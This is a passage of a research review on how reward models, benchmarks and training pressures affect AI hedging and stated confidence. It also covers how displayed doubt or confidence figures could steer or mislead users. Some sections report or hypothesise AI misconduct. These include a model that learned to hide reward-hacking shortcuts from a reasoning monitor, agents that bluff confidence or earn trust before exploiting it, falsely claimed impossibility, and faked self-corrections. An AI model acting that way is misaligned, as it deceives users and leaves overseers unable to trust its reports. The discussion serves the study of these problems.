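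That reward model is now old, but newer ones have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside four others, including the leader on a standard benchmark for reward models. The researchers took questions with known answers and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some of the answers. They reasoned that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All five models scored plain wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. A chatbot trained on such scores is rewarded for dropping the hedge whether or not its answer is right.

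The bias is partly correctable. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers and took the difference between the two averages. This gave them a direction, **p**, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activity **h** before the model computed its score:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

After this change, the reward models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could already pick out the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. These results concern the scores for one particular hedge, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on the corrected scores.

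Pressure for short answers may also discourage hedging, because a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that" lengthens an answer without adding facts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers penalise length, they remove hedging along with padding, although the paper doesn't test this directly. Product measures such as user satisfaction could have the same effect, since people in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with invented answers than with abstentions.

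Some graders reward too much hedging instead. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a way of training models to write image captions, using an AI judge that compares the claims in different captions. A model can get a higher reward from such a judge by hedging throughout. The method therefore allows a number of hedges that depends on the caption's length, and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each extra one. Five extra hedges reduce the reward by about 39%. This penalty discourages blanket hedging but doesn't check whether each hedge was warranted, so an honest caption for a very blurred photograph could also lose reward.

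### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmarks create a different pressure. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess might be right, so abstaining can never raise the expected score. Kalai and colleagues compare the models to students who bluff in an exam. They asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

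Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but that would lower its score on most leaderboards. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but an abstention could still score below an otherwise fair answer that contained invented facts.

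Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold that the test states in its instructions. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect to score, by answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer given with 80% confidence then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. One given with 70% confidence scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model does better to abstain.

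The table applies the rule to the informative system from the earlier discussion of calibration. That system is 90% confident on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. It is 40% confident on the other 40 and gets 16 right.

| Threshold (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it answers everything | Score if it abstains on the doubtful 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 70 | 54 |
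| 50% | 1 | 40 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 36 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 0 |

Under ordinary grading, the system loses 16 points by abstaining when it is unsure. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, abstaining raises its score. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a good result on a separate test for invented answers won't make up for a lower place on the leaderboards that developers watch. They also want the instructions to state the threshold. Otherwise, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does would each do better under different penalties, and developers would disagree about which penalty was fair.

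The argument shows what a model would do if it maximised its score, but not how much of current models' guessing comes from benchmarks. It also explains a shortage of abstentions better than a shortage of hedges, because a multiple-choice grader will usually give full marks to "I'm not sure, but B". The bias in reward models probably affects hedging words more than benchmarks do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave out hedges, omitted details and clarifying questions. They add that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still score higher by guessing when its search finds nothing.

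*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses nearly the same rule to train models rather than test them. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, for thresholds of 50% and about 99%. Ordinary training sets λ to zero, so the model should always answer.

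### Rewarding accurate confidence

A threshold shows only whether the model is sure enough to answer. To get an honest percentage, developers need a proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome, is one. Suppose a model states confidence p, and its answer has a true probability r of being right. The outcome is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is:

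r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the first is zero only when p equals r. If r is 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating either 50% or 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, not its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would do best to claim certainty.

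In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) built this into a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence figure, and its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. A model that states its true probability of being right, r, can expect a reward of r − r(1 − r), or r². This rises with r, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence avoids the penalty but earns a reward of 0.

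Some other proper scoring rules lack this protection. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer would earn zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues tried rewards that allow such gaming but showed no concrete evidence that it happens in practice.

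The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To vary how much information the model had, they removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They also tested the trained model on six other question sets, including maths and trivia.

| | Base model | Ordinary rewards | Calibration rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
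| **HotpotQA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Average calibration error (points) | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Other questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Average calibration error (points) | 40 | 46 | 21 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the calibration error almost equalled the share of wrong answers and the AUC was at chance, as they would be if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. Training with calibration rewards nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by one point. It also raised the AUC, which matters more to someone choosing which answers to check. A separate classifier trained to judge the ordinary model's answers did almost as well on HotpotQA (AUC 0.66) but worse on the other questions (0.58), and it required a second large model.

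An AUC of 0.69 is still modest, since even 0.76 helped people only slightly in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment. The calibration error on unfamiliar questions was also still 21 points, so users couldn't treat the figures as accurate outside the training subject. Later work has extended the method, for example by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning (*RL-ARC*, 2026).

### Training for a listener

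A model can state an accurate percentage and still mislead if its tone suggests a different level of confidence. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore trained models using how a listener would take their answers. One model, the speaker, gave ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, the listener, estimated how likely it was to accept each response. The researchers deleted the answer itself from the text so that the listener had to judge by the wording and details.

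They then ranked right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected highest, followed by right answers that it rejected, and then wrong answers that it accepted. They trained the speaker to produce the higher-ranked response in each pair. In effect, this rewarded the speaker for leaving the reader with the right belief instead of for pleasing the reader.

The researchers tested the result on five people, who accepted or rejected answers from a supposed teammate in a trivia game. They excluded questions whose answers the participants already knew. The d′ and c values below are calculated from the published counts.

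| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| d′ | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| c | −0.85 | −0.33 |

Acceptance of wrong answers fell by almost half, a significant change, while acceptance of right answers hardly moved. A useful display of doubt should produce this pattern, and here it came from the model's own wording rather than from hedges an experimenter had added to known mistakes. But only five people took part, and the rise in d′ has a rough margin of error of 0.9. The trained model also abstained on about a quarter of the questions in the automated tests, compared with less than 1% before training. If it did the same here, some of the wrong answers that people rejected may have been abstentions.

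Training also made the model more forceful when it was right. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100% confidence and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone offputting. A product team that measured user satisfaction might well train the model to drop the tone, which would also remove some of the information the tone carries.

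Including the listener in the speaker's training improved the listener's judgments more than training the speaker only to prefer right answers. The AUC of those judgments rose from 0.54 to 0.58 when the researchers trained for correctness alone, and to 0.74 when they included the listener. On a separate set of questions about common misconceptions, the model trained with the listener also became more truthful, with its score rising from 0.27 to 0.55, but its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

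### What laboratories ask for

The large AI companies say they want honest doubt. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around "five underlying values" (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about".

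An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec already listed "Express uncertainty" among its default behaviours, as Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. Anthropic, in the constitution it published in January 2026, likewise asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have.

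These documents set a goal that training has to achieve. A reward model that scores wrong answers stated without hedging higher than hedged answers can work against that goal, even if the developer sincerely holds it.

### Does the wording match the model's own uncertainty?

Asking a model to convey exactly the confidence it has means asking for faithful wording, which matches the model's internal uncertainty but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and a model asked for the year 20 times gives 1932 in 12 answers and other years in eight. "The bridge definitely opened in 1932" is then true but unfaithful, because "definitely" overstates the model's confidence. If the model gives the same wrong year all 20 times, "definitely" is faithful even though the answer is false. Faithful wording can therefore warn users only about errors where the model is uncertain.

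Models have long left most of their doubt out of ordinary answers. When Zhou and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions without mentioning certainty, only 5% of the answers contained a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. Prompting for such phrases raised the share to 65%, but 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong. The models' doubt did carry some information, since doubtful answers were right 32% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

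More recent models still give users a weak signal. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged without prompting on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A user who knew nothing else and rejected every hedged answer would follow 75.3% of the wrong answers and 88.9% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 0.5. Around 44% of the answers were wrong, so rejecting hedged answers instead of accepting every answer would raise good decisions from about 56 in 100 to 60. If the models were right 90% of the time and hedged at the same rates, it would lower good decisions from 90 in 100 to about 82.

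The models could easily have expressed some of the missing doubt. The test included questions that lacked an essential detail, as if someone asked who won the final without naming the competition. A model had to assume the missing detail to answer, and 52.0% of these answers were wrong. The models mentioned the gap or their assumption in only 27 of 471 attempts. They hedged on 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, which is not a significant difference.

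*Wrong with Confidence* compares hedges with correctness, so it can't show how many of the unhedged errors were unfaithful, since some may have involved no internal doubt. But in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, ordinary explanations lost much of the information in the models' token probabilities. The percentages that models stated in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, by contrast, were about as informative as a probe of the model's internal activity. The models and tasks differ, but these results suggest that users learn more about a model's uncertainty when a developer prompts the model for a number than when they have to infer the uncertainty from ordinary prose.

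### When training penalises admissions

A training accident at Google shows how a penalty can stop a model from admitting that it takes shortcuts without stopping the shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

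Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning could have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first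 run.

Hedges could disappear in the same way. A model can avoid a penalty for "I'm not sure" by learning the answer or by dropping the phrase, and dropping the phrase is easier and works on every question. The parallel is imperfect, because a model can stop taking shortcuts but can't simply stop being uncertain, so it has even fewer honest ways to avoid the penalty. Google's run also involved private reasoning rather than answers to users, and Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can't exempt a chatbot's answers in the same way, because the answers are what they are trying to improve, so they have to score hedges by whether they were warranted.

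## Can displayed doubt be used to mislead people?

Training can make a model's hedges unreliable without anyone intending it. A company that profits from users' choices, or a model that pursues some goal other than helping the user, could also put hedges in the wrong places on purpose. For example, an insurer's chatbot might say that it isn't sure whether the office opens on public holidays, then recommend the most expensive policy without expressing any doubt. The admission is true and harmless on its own, but it may make the recommendation look more honest than it is.

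### When is a hedge a sign of candour?

The answer depends on how often a dishonest adviser would hedge in the same situation. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that an adviser is candid. Candid advisers hedge 90% of the time in some situation, while strategic advisers, who say whatever serves them, hedge 30% of the time. After one hedge, the probability that the adviser is candid is:

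(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92

If the adviser doesn't hedge, the user's estimate of the probability that the adviser is honest falls to about 0.36, so strategic advisers have a good reason to start hedging. Once they hedge 90% of the time, as often as honest advisers do, a hedge should leave the user's estimate unchanged at 0.8. A user who hasn't noticed the change will still raise it to 0.92 after one hedge and to 0.99 after three.

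The damage depends on how bad the strategic advice is. If candid advisers are right 90% of the time and strategic ones 40%, the user should expect correct advice 80% of the time. A user who misreads one hedge expects it 86% of the time, rising to almost 90% after misreading three.

A chatbot can produce "I'm not sure" without penalty, and economists call such statements cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who makes a statement to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They showed that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's reveals only a broad range in which the truth lies. The receiver can expect to do better as their interests become more similar.

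Suppose an assistant's true confidence is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Users want to rely on it to exactly that degree, but its maker wants them to rely on it 10 points more. If users believed exact figures, the maker would inflate them, so users can't trust exact figures. The assistant can still credibly report "below 30%" or "above 30%". Users who know only the range will rely on the assistant to the average degree for that range, which is 15% or 65%. When the true figure is 30%, the maker wants 40% reliance, which is equally far from both. It prefers 15% when the true figure is lower and 65% when it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport the range. If the maker wants users to rely on the assistant at least 25 points too much, no boundary makes the reports credible, and users learn nothing from them.

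Statements can be informative despite a conflict of interest if false ones carry a penalty, such as a fine or lost customers. Doubt is also better evidence of candour when expressing it goes against the adviser's interests. For example, a shop may lose a sale if its chatbot questions whether a customer needs the more expensive laptop, but it loses nothing if the chatbot expresses doubt about where the laptop was made.

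Users still have to work out how advisers behave. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani ran a cheap-talk experiment with reporters who wanted to seem well informed. The people evaluating them had difficulty learning the reporters' strategies and reacted too strongly to whether a report proved accurate. More reassuringly, many reporters told the truth even when it was against their interest.

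### Honesty as an investment

An adviser who deals with the same people repeatedly has a reason to be honest, though perhaps only for a time. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), someone whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. The theory also describes when that person would gain by exploiting this credibility.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. In its model, a user can either do a task personally, which always works, or pay an agent that may fail. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. Honest agents report truthfully, while strategic agents care only about their fee, which they receive even if they fail. Suppose success is worth 10, doing the task personally costs 5 and the agent charges 2. Delegating saves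 3 but risks losing the 10, so the user gains on average only if the chance of success is above 70%.

Universal honesty can't last in this model. If users assumed that every agent was honest, they would blame bad luck when an agent reported high confidence and then failed. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

Bluffing can persist even when users expect it. Suppose 60% of tasks suit the agents, which succeed on 90% of those tasks and 30% of the rest. If three quarters of agents always report high confidence, and the others do so only on tasks that suit them, a task with a high-confidence report still has a 70% chance of success, which is just enough to justify the agent's fee.

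Arghal and colleagues analysed a two-round game in which a strategic agent can report low confidence in the first round to gain trust in the second. If every strategic agent claims high confidence in the first round, a user who sees a low report will conclude that the agent is honest and trust it in the second. A strategic agent can therefore give up one fee by admitting that a task is too hard, then bluff in the last round, when it no longer has a reputation to protect. The admission is true and saves the user from a bad purchase, so checking it would reveal nothing wrong. But as more strategic agents do this, a low report becomes weaker evidence of honesty.

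When Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's role, its incentives mostly led it to hide doubt rather than fake it. They told the model its true chance of success, so it could not be overconfident by mistake, yet it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that its reports lost users 68% of the gains they could have made by delegating. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from the reports, which even a user who understood the model's strategy could not recover.

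### Hedging everything to avoid blame

An adviser who hedges every answer can never make a confident mistake. If a chatbot adds "I may be wrong" to every drug dose, its maker can point to the warning after an accident. The warning makes the user responsible for catching errors but gives no clue about which dose to check.

An agent can also protect its reputation by avoiding a task. In the model by Arghal and colleagues, users must delegate a task to an agent to see whether it succeeds, so an agent that expects to fail can hide its weakness by discouraging them from delegating. Agents in the model report less confidence than they have only if users believe that honest agents are a minority.

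A model may even claim a limit that doesn't exist. For example, it might abandon a working solution and report that the task is impossible. The user may have no way to tell whether the obstacle is real.

### Harmless admissions before a contested claim

An adviser can also hedge on minor points to make an important one more convincing, as the insurer's chatbot did. Research on whether experts persuade better when they voice uncertainty gives this tactic only mixed support, and AI experiments have found little sign that hedging some answers makes the others more believable. Admitting a mistake may be more persuasive than hedging on minor points.

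Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page's correction and 4.79 after the expert's. One participant said Drew's willingness to check and correct statements made it "appear more honest".

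The experiment didn't include a group in which Drew made no mistake, or one in which its mistake went uncorrected. Self-correction may therefore have prevented a loss of trust without increasing trust. However, Sen and Lee cite research by Bluvstein and colleagues in which agents who corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents who made none. A designer could exploit this effect by programming a chatbot to make small mistakes and then correct them. Sen and Lee didn't test whether people who had seen Drew correct itself were more likely to believe its next false claim.

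### Confidence figures that steer choices

A designer can change people's decisions by altering the confidence figure shown with the advice, even if the advice stays the same. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) did this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, aiming to make people's final answers more accurate.

Participants chose between two answers about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income. They showed their answer and confidence by moving a pointer along a scale, saw advice marked on the same scale, and could then move the pointer again. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. Participants knew it was right about 80% of the time. Its confidence was roughly calibrated.

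In the first round of data collection, people moved their pointer after seeing the advice only about half the time, although the advice was more accurate than they were in every task. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict when people would move and another to predict how far. They then looked for the distortion that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. If A is the log-odds of the original confidence, the displayed confidence is:

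1 / (1 + e^−(α|A| + β))

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the confidence unchanged. If both are 1, 50% becomes 73%, 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The best values the researchers found also made the least certain advice look fairly sure.

They tested the distortion on 50 new American participants per task, showing some the original confidence figures and others the inflated ones. Final accuracy was higher with the inflated figures in nearly all tasks, especially the two in which the advice was most accurate. Among British participants, accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement was statistically significant with both countries combined.

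The distortion didn't change how the suggestions ranked by confidence, so it gave people no new information about which ones were wrong. It helped by making people rely more on advice that was better than their own judgment. In the researchers' simulations, the gain in accuracy fell from 3.1 points with 85% accurate advice to 0.7 points with 75% accurate advice. With a poor adviser, the same inflated figures would probably do harm.

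A good aim might justify altering the figures. Participants earned more for confident right answers, and the altered figures helped them give such answers. If people treat a displayed 90% as though it were 79%, as Nizri and colleagues assumed, showing a higher figure might even give them a more accurate impression.

But a distortion that suits the average user misleads anyone who reads percentages correctly. People also use confidence figures for decisions the designer didn't anticipate. For example, a patient who would seek a second opinion on any diagnosis with less than 70% confidence won't seek one if the system shows 60% confidence as 80%. Users who discover the practice may distrust accurate figures too.

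Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered figures can mislead users, and they do not propose the method for practical use. A well-meaning designer could instead show the true figure and openly recommend following the advice. This might work less well, since participants in the experiment already knew how accurate the advice was and still used it too little. But unlike secretly altering the figure, it would leave the choice with the user.

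The method also works for other aims. The researchers used it to reduce errors in people's final answers, but they note that this goal was an arbitrary choice. A shop with enough data on its customers could choose the confidence figures that lead them to buy the most laptops.

### Do people punish misplaced confidence?

Advisers have less reason to misstate their confidence if people stop believing those who do. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that mistakes damage confident witnesses more than unsure ones, in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read versions of a trial transcript. They generally found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one, but found the unsure witness more credible when the witness had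 been wrong about when a thief left the victim's room. A prosecution witness who was unsure and wrong was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as one who was confident and had made no error.

In the other experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an unsure one. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but preferred the unsure one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. Judging advisers this way penalizes false confidence, but it also rewards any adviser who hedges to protect their credibility in case an error is discovered.

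Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, showed that such punishment depends on learning whether the adviser was right. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, then saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Advisers were either about 95% or about 30% confident, and their estimates for five photographs in a row were either all correct or all wrong.

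In the first experiment, 184 people learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. On average, they rated wrong advisers' credibility at 2.23 if the advisers had been confident and 2.84 if unsure. They also followed inaccurate advisers less than accurate ones, but with no significant extra penalty for those who had been confidently wrong.

The second experiment, with 377 people, varied whether participants found out how accurate the adviser was. The table shows the average weight of advice, where 0 means ignoring the adviser's estimate and 1 means adopting it.

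| | Free feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident adviser | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Unsure adviser | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Accurate adviser | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Inaccurate adviser | 0.53 | 0.79 |

With free feedback, advisers' accuracy made a significant difference and their confidence did not. Without feedback, the reverse was true, and people followed confident advisers closely whether the advice was right or wrong.

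A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. They bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five when the adviser was unsure and 0.63 times when the adviser was confident. Among people who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for unsure ones.

These results make hedging a risky tactic for someone who wants people to believe a falsehood. Hedging the false claim itself makes it less persuasive and encourages listeners to check it. A liar does better to sound sure if listeners can't find out the truth, and hedging helps mainly when they are likely to discover a mistake later.

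### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

An adviser can disclose a conflict of interest instead of admitting doubt. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally don't discount biased advice as much as they should, even when disclosure tells them why it might be wrong. Disclosure can also lead advisers to exaggerate more, both because they feel they have been fair and because they expect listeners to discount what they say.

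Listeners can therefore end up worse off. Suppose an adviser who doesn't disclose a commission overstates a fund's annual return by four percentage points. If the adviser discloses the commission but overstates the return by seven points, and listeners subtract two, their estimate is five points too high instead of four. In a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers again found that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

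Experimental results are mixed. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) note that some experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and social norms reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure looks most effective in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes might similarly make its maker feel freer to release an unreliable product. This is speculative, because the research on disclosure is about people who give biased advice, not companies that warn about errors.

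### Does a good record make an AI's falsehoods more believable?

If an AI can earn credibility with honest answers and then use that credibility to spread a falsehood, a good record should make it more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible.

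On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to the model's answer.

| | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
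| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Experiment 4, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |

In Experiments 1 and 2, the fifth question was one that participants had felt very unsure about, which made them easy to persuade. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Even so, when participants had feedback and the model had been right four times, two thirds of them gave up their correct answer.

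The fourth experiment also included human advisers, who persuaded people 51% of the time after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. That difference was not significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect software to behave more consistently than a person, or that human advisers often couldn't explain even the right answers convincingly.

The model's good record seems to have preserved trust more than created it. In Experiment 4, the model persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record. The rise to 90% by the last question was not significant. However, the model was right more often on the first question than on the last, which made the starting rate look high. In an exploratory comparison that avoided this problem, the rate rose from 74% to 90%.

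A model's track record affected its persuasiveness only when users received feedback. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. Someone who wants to mislead users who get no feedback doesn't need to build credibility first, with harmless admissions or anything else.

People who did get feedback could tell that the model was unreliable, but not why. In Experiment 1, those who had the consistently wrong model rated honest errors almost as likely as deliberate deception (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A model that apologises for "getting confused" could therefore pass off a deliberate falsehood as a mistake.

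These experiments varied the model's record, not its hedging. Researchers studying AI persuasion more generally have also paid little attention to expressed doubt. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, since updated to cover work up to October 2025. They list five main influences on how persuasive a model is, which include its size and whether it personalises its arguments but not whether it expresses doubt.

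Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment that arranged an AI's hedges to make people believe something false, so this form of exploitation is inferred, not demonstrated. The closest evidence comes from Gaertig and Simmons, whose participants followed random baseball forecasts slightly more often when the forecasts came with a range. To test this directly, researchers could have a chatbot hedge on several harmless points with only half the participants, then make the same false claim to everyone, and compare how many people in each group believe it.

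## What helps users act well on the doubt they are shown?

Knowing that an AI's answer has a 70% chance of being right isn't enough to decide whether to follow it. Users also need to know their own chance of being right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a user is right 60% of the time on such questions, and the user and the AI disagree. If their errors are independent, the probability that the AI is right is:

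(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61

The user should switch to the AI's answer. But a user who is right 60% of the time but feels 80% sure will get 0.37 from the same calculation and keep their own answer, which is less likely to be right, even though the AI's stated confidence was accurate.

People weigh advice against their own confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which each extra point of confidence before the advice was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. This helps only if people are more confident when they are more often right. In the same experiment, adding explanations to the AI's predictions raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but didn't make them more accurate.

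### How sure users are of themselves

In the city-photograph experiment, telling people that an AI was overconfident made them warier but no more accurate. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) focused instead on people's confidence in themselves. They ran three experiments with the same kind of census income questions that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy used.

In the first study, 94 people answered 20 questions before and after getting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The less closely people's confidence matched their accuracy, the more wrong advice they followed and the more correct advice they rejected. About half the participants also saw the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than the others but also fewer correct ones, and were no more accurate.

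The second experiment tested three ways of correcting people's confidence, without any AI. Some of the 241 participants had to say why their answer might be wrong, some could bet on their answers, and some first did 20 practice questions with feedback on their accuracy and confidence. All three groups answered more accurately than a group without help. Betting had no significant effect on how closely people's confidence matched their accuracy, but the other two methods brought confidence closer to accuracy. People without help rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in those two groups did, although it matched their accuracy less closely.

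Ma and colleagues chose feedback for the third experiment, in which 117 people again received AI advice with a confidence figure. Those who had practised with feedback sided more often than the others with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. They rejected fewer correct suggestions, followed about as many wrong ones and made more accurate final decisions.

However, the practice also improved people's own answers, which were right 78% of the time before they saw any advice. Someone who already has the right answer doesn't need to switch, so underreliance can fall without better use of advice. When people and the AI initially disagreed, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so there is little evidence that the practice helped people decide when to follow the AI. Because they sided with the more confident party, people who had practised also made more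 errors than the others when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right.

In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, feedback also helped people interpret an AI's confidence, so practice with known answers could help people judge both their own confidence and the AI's. But a person's confidence may not stay independent of the AI's. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people answer 40 of the same kind of income questions alone, 40 with an AI whose confidence averaged about 80%, and 40 more alone. People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer afterward. Their own accuracy remained at about 64%, so someone whose confidence rose from 70% to 75% would have become more overconfident.

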